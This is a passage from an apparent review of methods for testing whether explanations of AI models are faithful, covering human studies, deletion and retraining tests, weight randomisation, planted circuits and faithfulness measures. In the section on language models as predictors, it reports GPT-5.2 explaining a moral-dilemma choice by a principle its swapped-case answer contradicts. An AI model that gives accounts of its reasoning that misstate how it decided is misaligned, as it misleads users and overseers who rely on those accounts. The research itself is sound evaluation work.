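Scores in the first experiment were also high because the test was easy. The two new photographs were among those that activated the unit most and least. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the same kind of test on 767 units from nine models. With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for every model, and larger or newer models were no easier to understand. When they took the new photographs from the 99th percentile of activation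 instead of the very top, accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic images it fell almost to chance. People could match the extremes without understanding how the unit responds to more ordinary pictures.

A later experiment revealed another weakness in the 2023 study, whose reference images included photographs that barely activated the unit. Participants could sometimes use these to rule out the wrong option without knowing what the unit detects. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the unit. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for the model ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32.

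In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and conclude that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable, because it is about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 is only 23 above. But ResNet-50 had less room to improve. Dividing each gain by the distance from its baseline to 100% gives nearly equal results, 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32. The control is good evidence against the original ranking but not much evidence that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable.

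Colin's team then removed the two options. Participants saw what activates a feature and clicked where they expected it to appear in a new photograph, or described the feature in their own words. Across 377 participants and six models, people understood the features of ViT-B, a model trained only to label photographs, better than those of four newer general-purpose models of similar size, including CLIP. On a scale where chance is 50, the clicks scored 86 for ViT-B and 71 for DINOv2, the lowest of the six, even though people were most confident when they described DINOv2's features.

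The right answer is less certain for the clicks than for the forced choice. The researchers scored the clicks against a heatmap of where the feature responds, and that heatmap is itself the output of an explanation method. Scoring with a second heatmap method gave broadly the same ranking of models, so the main result probably doesn't depend on which method is used.

### Why a convincing explanation can be wrong

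People may prefer a map that neatly outlines the surfer even if the classifier relies on the foam. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) found weak evidence of this preference in *HIVE*. People used heatmaps to pick the correct label from four options whose names were hidden, and they were slightly less accurate when told what the photograph showed. The researchers suggest that people then preferred maps that covered the named object well, even though this wasn't a good clue.

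HIVE consists of 19 experiments with 50 people each. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird, a classifier's prediction and an explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the right one, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The researchers hid the species names so that people couldn't rely on what they knew about birds. Of the methods tested, Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the photograph to parts of training photographs.

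| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right species picked when the classifier was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, people believed more than half of the classifier's errors. When the classifier was wrong, they picked the right species only 26.4% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet. But HIVE had no group that judged predictions without explanations, because the names were hidden and such a group would have had no basis for judging. So the results show that people trusted errors while looking at explanations, but they don't show how much of that trust the explanations caused.

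Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) included the missing group in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. Half the answers were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, who earned a bonus for judging the answers correctly. The percentages in this table, which show how many wrong answers people accepted, are calculated from the accuracy figures in the paper.

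| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| The full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The one-sided argument did raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but the full trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong ones by only two. People who saw the full trace judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as those who saw arguments on both sides. Each figure for wrong answers is also based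 on only about 100 judgements, which gives a standard error of about five points, so the differences between those figures could be due to chance.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports a larger effect. Participants made a choice, saw an AI suggestion with an explanation and could then switch. When the suggestion was wrong, people with no experience of AI switched to it 40.2% of the time on average across explanation types, but 73.3% of the time when the explanation was text. Bar charts misled people with AI experience most often, at 59.0%.

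Explanations don't always have this effect. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) ran a randomised trial in which people guessed a person's age from a photograph with a model's help. Seeing the model's prediction made people more accurate, but none of the visual explanations, including those generated at random without reference to the photograph, significantly changed their accuracy or their trust in the model. People may find a heatmap easier to ignore than a written argument for an answer.

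### Language models in place of participants

Experiments with people are slow, so researchers increasingly ask a language model to make the predictions instead. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A model answered a yes/no question, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted what it would answer after one or two details about the patient had changed, first without the explanation and then with it.

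If $A$ is the predictors' average accuracy, the researchers report

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

which they call the normalised simulatability gain. It is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the gain is 5 of a possible 20 points, or 25%.

The explanations helped the predictors for all 18 models, with gains of 11% to 37%, but depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men, contrary to that explanation.

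Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in another company's family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, so 88% of it remained. The other four families kept more, up to 95%. The replacement models had no access to how the first model reached its answer, so most of the benefit came from having a sensible argument for the answer. The researchers emphasise the remaining difference, which was consistent and suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack.

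A language model can also predict well without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, for example one that guesses people's professions from short biographies. As in Hase and Bansal's test, the classifier was wrong on half of the inputs. A language model given the names of the possible labels, but no examples or explanations, still scored above 70% on several datasets. Always giving the true label would score 50%, so the predictor must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, evidently because the same texts are hard for both models to classify.

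Because so much of the score comes from sources other than the explanation, good and bad explanations can get similar scores. One method described the classifier's concept of a dentist with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", and another used "Scholarship" and "Professor". Both methods averaged 71.2% on a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons.

Researchers can block this shortcut by replacing the label names with codes, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class 0". Poché and colleagues show that this creates another shortcut. They invented an explanation that only names the predicted class, from which the predictor can learn that Class 0 means "surgeon". This explanation beat every real method, even though it contains no information about how the classifier decides. They recommend including it in every such test, along with more of the classifier's errors and several language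 models as predictors.

Even a well-designed test of this kind measures how much an explanation helps a language model, and it may help people much less. When Hong and Roth ran their test with language models as well as people, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, compared with two for people. The language models could decline to predict, while people had to guess, so the figures aren't fully comparable. But on the questions that people had answered, the language model made the same prediction as they did only about 60% of the time, when random guesses would agree 50% of the time.

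### Swapping in an explanation of another input

People may do better with an explanation simply because it makes them look more carefully. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) describes a control for this. One group learned to predict a classifier's outputs using real attribution maps, another had no maps, and a third had maps of the parts of a photograph that stand out to the eye, made independently of the classifier. If the maps helped only by making people look more carefully, the third group should have done better than the group with no maps, but it did worse.

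A stricter control uses a real explanation that belongs to a different input, much like giving a decoder the recording from another trial. For the surfer classifier, researchers could show people a photograph and its label, then ask what the classifier will answer once part of the photograph is painted out. One group sees no map, a second sees the photograph's own map, and a third sees the map from another photograph that the classifier also labelled "surfer". Suppose each group has 50 people and the results are as follows (the figures are invented):

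| Map | Accuracy | Gain over no map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | |
| From another surfer photograph | 68% | 8 points |
| From this photograph | 72% | 12 points |

Comparing only the first and last rows would show a gain of 12 points. Eight of those points remain when the map belongs to another photograph, so only four depend on having the right map. The other eight might come from closer attention, or from something true of the classifier in general, such as a tendency to rely on the lower half of the picture, where the waves are.

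Whether that four-point difference could be due to chance depends on how much individual scores vary. If they have a standard deviation of 12 points, each group's average has a standard error of $12/\sqrt{50} \approx 1.7$ points, and the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The 12-point gain is five times that standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The four-point difference has a 95% interval from about −1 to 9 points, which includes zero, so the experiment would not have shown that people used what was specific to this photograph.

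The group without maps is still necessary. If the wrong map had lowered accuracy from 60% to 52%, the right one would beat it by 20 points, but eight of those points would come from the wrong map making people less accurate. The choice of photograph for the wrong map also matters. A map made from a picture of doughnuts might highlight an empty patch of sky, and people would notice that it didn't fit.

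### When usefulness is the aim

Someone who designs explanations for doctors or engineers could fairly object that an explanation only needs to help its user. A doctor who catches more of a model's mistakes is better off even if the explanation gets the model's reasoning wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, includes a measure of how much more often people fix a model's error when they have an explanation. In Palod's experiment, the arguments for and against an answer didn't describe DeepSeek R1's computation at all, but they could still be the best thing to show a user.

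That aim calls for testing the decision itself, because how much people like explanations is a poor substitute. HIVE's participants said a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 points more accurate before they preferred it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points for high-risk ones such as self-driving cars. Yet in the same experiments the explanations did little to help people spot errors, so giving up 10.9 points of accuracy for them would be a mistake.

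An explanation can also help people without being faithful. Suppose the surfer classifier responds to the horizon, but an explanation attributes its answers to waves. Nearly every photograph with waves also has a horizon, so people who believe the explanation will still predict the classifier's answers well. To find out whether the waves or the horizon produce the label, researchers have to change one without the other and record what the classifier does. A faithful explanation may also get poor results because it is too complicated for people to use. ProtoTree's tree for birds has 511 decision points, and the full process overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so Kim and colleagues showed participants the model's earlier decisions and asked them to make only the last two.

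## Testing explanations of AI models by intervention

Researchers can change one part of a network's input or one set of its weights and run it again, and any difference in the output comes from that change. For example, they can paint out the waves in a photograph of a surfer, but not the horizon, and rerun a classifier. They can't run this test on someone imagining a surfer, because no participant can imagine him in exactly the same way twice while one detail in the brain changes.

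### Deleting and inserting pixels

An attribution map ranks the pixels of a photograph by importance, and the deletion test checks the ranking. Researchers:

1. replace the highest-ranked few per cent of the pixels with a neutral value, such as the average colour of the training photographs;
2. record the probability that the classifier now gives to its original label;
3. repeat with the next few per cent until nothing is left;
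4. calculate the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels removed.

In the deletion test, a small area under the probability curve is good, because removing important pixels should lower the probability quickly. The insertion test starts from a blank picture and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is good.

In this invented example, the foam, the board, the man and the sky each fill a quarter of the photograph, and the classifier relies mostly on the foam. One map ranks the foam first, then the board, the man and the sky. The other ranks the man first, then the board, the foam and the sky.

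| Share removed or restored | Deletion, foam first | Deletion, man first | Insertion, foam first | Insertion, man first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Area | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

The area counts the two end values at half weight. For the first column it is

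$$0.25 \times \left(\tfrac{0.90}{2} + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + \tfrac{0.05}{2}\right) \approx 0.29.$$

The map that starts with the foam wins both tests.

These tests are still standard. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses both tests, with 100 steps and the average training colour. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, which would give 0.38 for the first map above and −0.09 for the second. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) changes 5% of the tokens (words or parts of words) at a time and records how often the model's answer flips.

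The two tests can rank methods differently. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found that insertion tended to favour maps that highlight broad areas, and did not rank methods by insertion alone.

### The problem of unnatural inputs

Covering the foam with a grey patch produces an image unlike a photograph of a calm sea or anything else in the classifier's training data. The probability may fall because the foam mattered or because the patch itself disrupts the classification.

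Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* how large the second effect can be. Their network labelled 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way labelled 63.53% correctly, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information needed, but the original network couldn't use it.

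The result also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods with different replacements, including noise, a single colour and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement.

They prove that this happens even for a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs. Suppose two inputs have values 1 and 5 and weights 3 and 1. If researchers replace an input with zero, the output falls by the weight times the value, which is 3 for the first input and 5 for the second, so the second matters more. If they instead add random noise between 0 and 1, the output changes on average by half the weight, which is 1.5 for the first input and 0.5 for the second, so the first matters more. Both rankings are correct because removing an input and disturbing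 it slightly are different interventions.

Insertion rankings changed much less with the replacement, but Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score came from pictures far from anything in the training data. The test starts with a completely artificial picture, so it favours maps that quickly make the picture look normal again. None of the replacements they tried both removed the information and kept the pictures natural. They propose generating, for each network, a replacement image that produces values of zero in the network's second-to-last layer. This improves the trade-off but doesn't eliminate it.

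### Retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues address this problem with a test they call ROAR (remove and retrain). They make a map for every photograph in the training and test sets, replace the highest-ranked pixels, and train new networks from scratch on the altered photographs. If the highest-ranked pixels are the important ones, the new networks should do badly. As controls, they also rank pixels at random and with an edge detector, neither of which uses the network.

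Three widely used methods did no better than the random ranking. The first was the gradient map, the simple method based on slight changes to each pixel. The second, integrated gradients, adds up such gradients along a path from a blank picture to the photograph. The third, guided backpropagation, computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy maps, clearly beat the random ranking.

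To justify retraining, Hooker and colleagues made artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features carried information about the answer. They tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative features first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until all 12 were gone.

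This result can also be read as supporting the deletion test. All 16 features contain the same random noise, so a linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to cancel out noise in the other four. The original model therefore does depend on those 12, while the retrained model has learned to predict without them. ROAR shows which features are useful for the task, whereas an attribution map is supposed to show which ones this particular model uses. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) makes the more general objection that a finding about the retrained model may not hold for the original.

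ROAR can also give a good map a poor score. Suppose a map outlines the surfer exactly, so the altered photograph contains a grey silhouette of a man on a board. The new network can learn to recognise the silhouette, and its high accuracy then lowers the map's score. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes this problem and an earlier remedy, ROAD, which fills the gap with noisy values that hide its outline.

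Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, found a different way that ROAR can leak the label. Many maps give some pixels negative scores, meaning that they count against the label. For example, a classifier that chooses between "surfer" and "sailing boat" might treat waves as stronger evidence for a boat. ROAR then removes the waves from boat photographs, where their scores are positive, but leaves them in surfer photographs, where their scores are negative. Waves now appear only in the surfer photographs, so the new network can label every picture by checking for waves.

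Cai and colleagues therefore keep the highest-ranked pixels instead of removing them, so a good map should lead to high accuracy. In the version that needs the least computation, they retrain only the network's final layer, using 10% of the training data and 10% of the usual number of passes. This is about 100 times faster than full retraining. Keeping most of the original network also partly addresses the objection that ROAR tests a different model.

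In small experiments by Cai and colleagues, all three methods looked worse than random under ROAR with 90% of the pixels removed. When they kept the top pixels instead, integrated gradients consistently ranked first. They count this in favour of the new test because integrated gradients has the strongest theory behind it. That argument is partly circular, since researchers run such tests to find out whether methods with good theories work in practice.

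On SwinT, a newer type of image network, integrated gradients did hardly better than random even in the new test. Cai and colleagues suspect that the method is at fault rather than the test. A small example shows how the method can fail. If the output is $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ and both inputs are 1, integrated gradients compares them with a starting point where both are 0. The two inputs stay equal along the path between these points, so both get a score of zero, even though changing either one alone to 0 would raise the output from 0 to 1.

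### Randomising the weights

Researchers can also change the network and check whether the map changes too. This is like giving a brain decoder a null input, except that it destroys what the network has learned rather than the information in its input.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) progressively replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input. After each step they made a new saliency map and measured its similarity to the original. They also randomised single layers on their own and, in a separate test, trained networks on photographs with shuffled labels.

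When the researchers randomised the network's layers, gradient maps changed substantially, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which highlights regions using the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, even with every layer randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. People can easily mistake such a map for a good explanation because in a photograph of a surfer, for example, most of the edges belong to the surfer.

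The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the researchers considered if scores were positive or negative when comparing the maps. When they ignored the signs, the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, but when they included the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) points out that a useless method can easily pass this test. Adebayo's measures of similarity include SSIM, whose formula contains the covariance between two pictures. Two maps of random noise have a covariance of about zero and so a very low SSIM, which counts as nearly the best possible result. Gradient maps tend to be noisy, which may be part of the reason they do well.

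A faithful map should stay partly the same when researchers randomise a network's upper layers. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of plain sky, the patch can't affect the output, so the map should leave it blank both before and after. Some networks also have connections that carry signals past a randomised layer. In one such network, ResNet-34, Binder and colleagues found that the scores for different labels after randomising a layer were clearly correlated with the scores before, so the network had changed less than the test assumes.

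They also found that guided backpropagation, which fails the randomisation test, clearly beat several gradient methods when they blurred parts of the photograph and measured the effect on the output. These findings are compatible because a map of edges may happen to cover the surfer. Blurring what it highlights then affects the label, even though the method would produce the same map for an untrained network.

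A method can also fail the original test because of the pictures used. In a picture with a single object, a map may highlight that object regardless of what the network has learned. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with pictures that contained more than one object, only one of which determined the label, and both gradient maps and guided backpropagation passed.

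Weight randomisation is still in use. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* includes a version of it on 100 pictures, alongside deletion and insertion tests. Weight randomisation is most useful for ruling maps out. If a map stays the same after all the weights are randomised, researchers shouldn't use it to find faults in what the network has learned. Passing is weak evidence in a map's favour, because noise also passes.

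### Models with a known mechanism

None of these tests compares an explanation with a known correct one. Researchers can make that comparison by building a network whose mechanism they know.

Tracr is a program that converts a short piece of code into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Its users know which part of the network performs each step because they wrote the code. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 85 transformers trained to follow the same circuits as networks made by Tracr. During training, the researchers swapped internal values between inputs and adjusted each network to respond as the known circuit would. The resulting networks have known mechanisms and weights learned through training.

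Another network in the collection follows a simplified version of a circuit researchers proposed for GPT-2, an early language model. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

A method for finding circuits can then be scored on precision and recall. If the true circuit has six parts and the method returns eight, of which five are correct, its precision is 5/8 (63%) and its recall is 5/6 (83%).

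Researchers can also design the training data so that they know which part of a picture a network should use. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks*, one network learned to name the digit in a picture and another learned to name the shape in it. A correct map must highlight the digit for the first network and the shape for the second in the same picture. For the surfer classifier, researchers could add a small red square to every surfer photograph and to no others. They would still need to confirm that the network relies on the square, for example by adding the square to a photograph of a pizza and checking whether the label becomes "surfer". The network might still be using the waves, in which case a map that did not highlight the square would be correct.

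Success on networks with planted circuits may not carry over to ordinary networks, and this is hard to check because ordinary networks have no known circuit to score against. The GPT-2-style network in *InterpBench* has six layers with four attention heads each, far fewer than a modern language model has, and it learned only one task. A large model may spread a task over many parts that also do other things. Finding the planted circuit also doesn't show that GPT-2 itself uses it, because the researchers put it in the test network. Failure is more informative, because a method that misses a known circuit in a tiny network is unlikely to do better in a large one.

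### Testing the measures themselves

A measure of faithfulness should give a faithful explanation a higher score than an unfaithful one. Diagnosticity is how often it does. For a set $Z$ of pairs, each with a faithful explanation $u$ and an unfaithful one $v$, the diagnosticity of a measure $F$ is

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v)\in Z}\mathbf{1}[F(u) > F(v)].$$

It is hard to know which explanations are faithful. Earlier work used random attribution scores as unfaithful explanations, but random text doesn't work as an explanation in words. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, solved this by editing facts in language models. They edited one copy of a model to represent the singer Rihanna as a researcher, and another to represent her as a lawyer. When asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both copies should answer "no", but for different reasons.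 The explanation "She is a researcher" is then faithful to the first copy but not to the second.

They tested seven measures on two language models and four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering questions that need several steps. They applied one measure, CC-SHAP, both to explanations written after an answer and to reasoning written before it. The averages below are calculated from their published scores and weight each combination of model and task equally.

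| Measure | What it checks | Average | Average without analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | Whether the same input words influence the answer and the reasoning | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Paraphrasing | Whether the answer survives rewording of the reasoning | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | Whether the same input words influence the answer and the explanation | 0.55 | 0.52 |
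| Adding Mistakes | Whether errors in the reasoning change the answer | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Filler Tokens | Whether replacing the reasoning with dots changes the answer | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Early Answering | Whether cutting the reasoning short changes the answer | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Simulatability | Whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Counterfactual Edits | Whether the explanation mentions an added word that changed the answer | 0.00 | 0.00 |

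Zaman and Srivastava compare these scores with 0.50, the score expected from a measure that rates explanations at random. Most of the scores are close to 0.50. Paraphrasing scores above 0.50 in all eight combinations of task and model, but the difference is significant in only five.

The scores near zero are weaker evidence against these measures than they appear, because the formula counts every tie as a failure. Simulatability and Counterfactual Edits produce coarse results and often score the two explanations the same. Ties can lower a score greatly. On fact-checking with one of the models, Filler Tokens scored 0.008 as a yes/no measure and 0.824 when it recorded how much the answer's probability changed. Counting each tie as half right would make it fair to compare the scores with 0.50.

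The analogy scores are doubtful for another reason. The researchers checked their edits by testing whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. For analogies, the models did so less than half of the time, so some of the "faithful" explanations may not have been faithful. CC-SHAP's scores for reasoning on this task were 0.318 for one model and 0.939 for the other, a difference that is hard to interpret if the labels are unreliable. Paraphrasing ranks first when the analogies are excluded.

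Even that lead depends on the type of edit. In the main experiment, the researchers put the false fact in the model's prompt and didn't change its weights. When they used the MEMIT method to change one model's weights, Paraphrasing's score fell from 0.561 to 0.478 on fact-checking and from 0.609 to 0.487 on counting objects. Researchers therefore can't yet use this ranking to choose a measure with confidence. There is stronger evidence that popular measures often fail to detect when an explanation contradicts information in the model's prompt.

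### Why measures disagree

Faithfulness measures also disagree with each other about the same explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces this disagreement to three choices involved in designing any such measure: how to interpret the explanation as a testable claim, which changed inputs to use to test that claim, and how to combine the results. The paper describes eight measures in terms of these choices, including the four below.

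| Measure | Claim | Changed inputs | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | The scores predict how much the output will change | Random changes | Average squared error |
| Comprehensiveness | The output depends on the selected features | One input without those features | A single difference |
| Sufficiency | The selected features are enough for the output | One input with only those features | A single difference |
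| Insertion | The highest-ranked features restore the output quickly | Several inputs, each with more features restored | Average output |

A numerical example from their appendix shows how the first three can each choose a different winner. The original has four unnamed features, which are the board, the man, the foam and the sky in this version. The classifier's score for "surfer" is 20 with all four regions present. Removing the board alone lowers the score by 12, the man by 3, the foam by 2 and the sky by 1. With only two regions left, the score is:

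- 1 for the board and the man;
- 7 for the man and the foam;
- 6 for the foam and the sky;
- 5 for the board and the sky.

Three maps give the regions different scores. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only each map's top two regions.

| Map (board, man, foam, sky) | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
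| A (12, 3, 2, 1) | Board, man | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B (2, 4, 3, 1) | Man, foam | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C (2, 1, 4, 3) | Foam, sky | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Map A perfectly predicts the effect of removing each region. But its top two regions, the board and the man, aren't enough to produce the label, because they score only 1 on their own. Map B's top two regions keep the most of the original score, 7 out of 20. Removing map C's top two regions lowers the score the most, because only the board and the man remain.

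Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, also show that measures can conflict, but argue that a single map can be the best on ten of them at once. Their proof needs a map in which removing a group of regions with a higher total score always has at least as large an effect as removing a group with a lower total. No such map exists for the example above. Given the effects of removing single regions, the board must score higher than the man, the man higher than the foam, and the foam higher than the sky. The board and the man together must then score higher than the foam and the sky together. Yet removing the board and the man lowers the output by 14, while removing the foam and the sky lowers it by 19. When inputs act in combination, as they do in most networks, there may be no map that satisfies every measure.

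Guo and colleagues also trained a network to produce maps, and it scored best overall on the ten measures. But they had used those measures to select its training examples, so the scoring is again circular. The same applies to methods that directly optimise the deletion and insertion areas, as in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*.

### A refused loan

Shanklin and colleagues apply their analysis to credit refusals, where the choice of measure affects people. A US lender that refuses someone credit must state the "principal reasons". Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with a method called B-Shap. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, changes the factors one at a time from the reference values to the applicant's, and averages each factor's effect over every possible order of changes.

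In Shanklin's example, the model calculates the log-odds that the applicant will default. A short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. B-Shap gives each of the two linked factors 2, because whichever switches second gets the whole 4 and each comes second in half of the orders.

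| Factor | B-Shap score | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Correcting both would lower the log-odds of default by 5.5, but correcting late payments and high use of credit would lower them by 7. If the lender's figure for use of credit were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it, even though fixing that error would divide the odds by about 55 ($e^4$).

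Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work. Suppose the model adds 4 if *either* factor is bad, and both are. Correcting only one then changes nothing, so both would get zero and the notice might mention neither. B-Shap would again give each factor 2, so it can't distinguish an applicant who needs to fix only one problem from an applicant who needs to fix both.

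The law requires accurate reasons but doesn't specify how to divide a joint effect, so it doesn't settle the matter. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the reference profile should be close to the approval threshold, because a notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it. The Wells Fargo researchers allow such a profile, but their illustration uses a much stronger applicant.

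### Whether any measure can replace the right answer

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, argue that no measure of faithfulness is universally valid, and that nobody can establish how much more reliable one measure is than another without knowing the model's true reasoning. For chest X-rays, they want a doctor to approve every explanation before the patient sees it, but a doctor can judge only whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model.

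Shanklin and colleagues think that the measures disagree because they test different claims, and that the intended use of an explanation should determine which claim to test. This view fits the evidence better because every measure in the example with three maps was calculated exactly, so there was no error to correct. Someone who wants to know what would change the label needs a different map from someone who wants to know what is enough to produce it.

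A precise claim can still be the wrong one to test. A deletion score measures exactly how a classifier responds to grey patches, but users want to know how it would respond if the sea were calm. A photograph edited to show a calm sea would be a better test, though researchers would have to check that the edit changed nothing else.

All eight of Shanklin's measures are also limited because they use only the model's outputs. Two networks could give the same output for every input but compute it differently, and any given map would then get the same scores for both. To test a claim about what happens inside a network, researchers have to change its internal values and record the effects.

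## Testing text descriptions of a model's internal states

A language model can describe the numbers inside another model, much as MIRAGE makes a picture from voxel values. It will write a fluent sentence even when those numbers contain no useful information, so its descriptions need the same kinds of controls that brain decoders do.

### Describing features

When a language model reads a word, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called an activation. A single number is usually involved in many unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to describe. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activation as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and learns to recover the original activation from that list. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used lists 64 times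 as long as the activation, with 32 nonzero entries at a time. Researchers call each entry a feature and hope that it stands for one thing, such as surfing. A language model then describes the feature from passages that strongly activate it.

To score a description, researchers check how well another language model, the judge, can use it to predict when the feature is active. There are three common versions of this test:

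- **Simulation.** The judge predicts how strongly the feature responds to each word in a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.
- **Detection.** The judge picks out the passages that activate the feature from a set that includes passages that don't.
- **Fuzzing.** Every passage has some words marked, and the judge says where the marks fall on words that activate the feature.

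Simulation takes a lot of computation, so Heap and colleagues mainly used fuzzing. They report the probability that the judge ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one, which would be 50% if the judge were guessing.

The right answers come from the model's recorded activations, so no person has to find the description convincing. But the score depends on the distractors, as it does for reconstructed pictures. Suppose a feature responds only to passages about surfing. The judge, which applies each description literally, sees 100 of these passages, half of them about competitions, and 100 random passages, five of them about other sports.

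| Description | Accuracy, random distractors | Accuracy, distractors all about other sports |
|---|---|---|
| "Surfing" | 100% | 100% |
| "Sport" | 97.5% | 50% |
| "Surfing competitions" | 75% | 75% |

With random distractors, the judge makes only five mistakes out of 200 when given "sport", which is much too broad, but 50 when given "surfing competitions", which is too narrow. A researcher who chose descriptions by this score would therefore tend to choose broad ones.

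Some real descriptions are broader still. One feature responded to the letters "lat" in words such as "latimes" and "Dovlatov". The language model in Heap's experiment described it as "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts", then listed examples.

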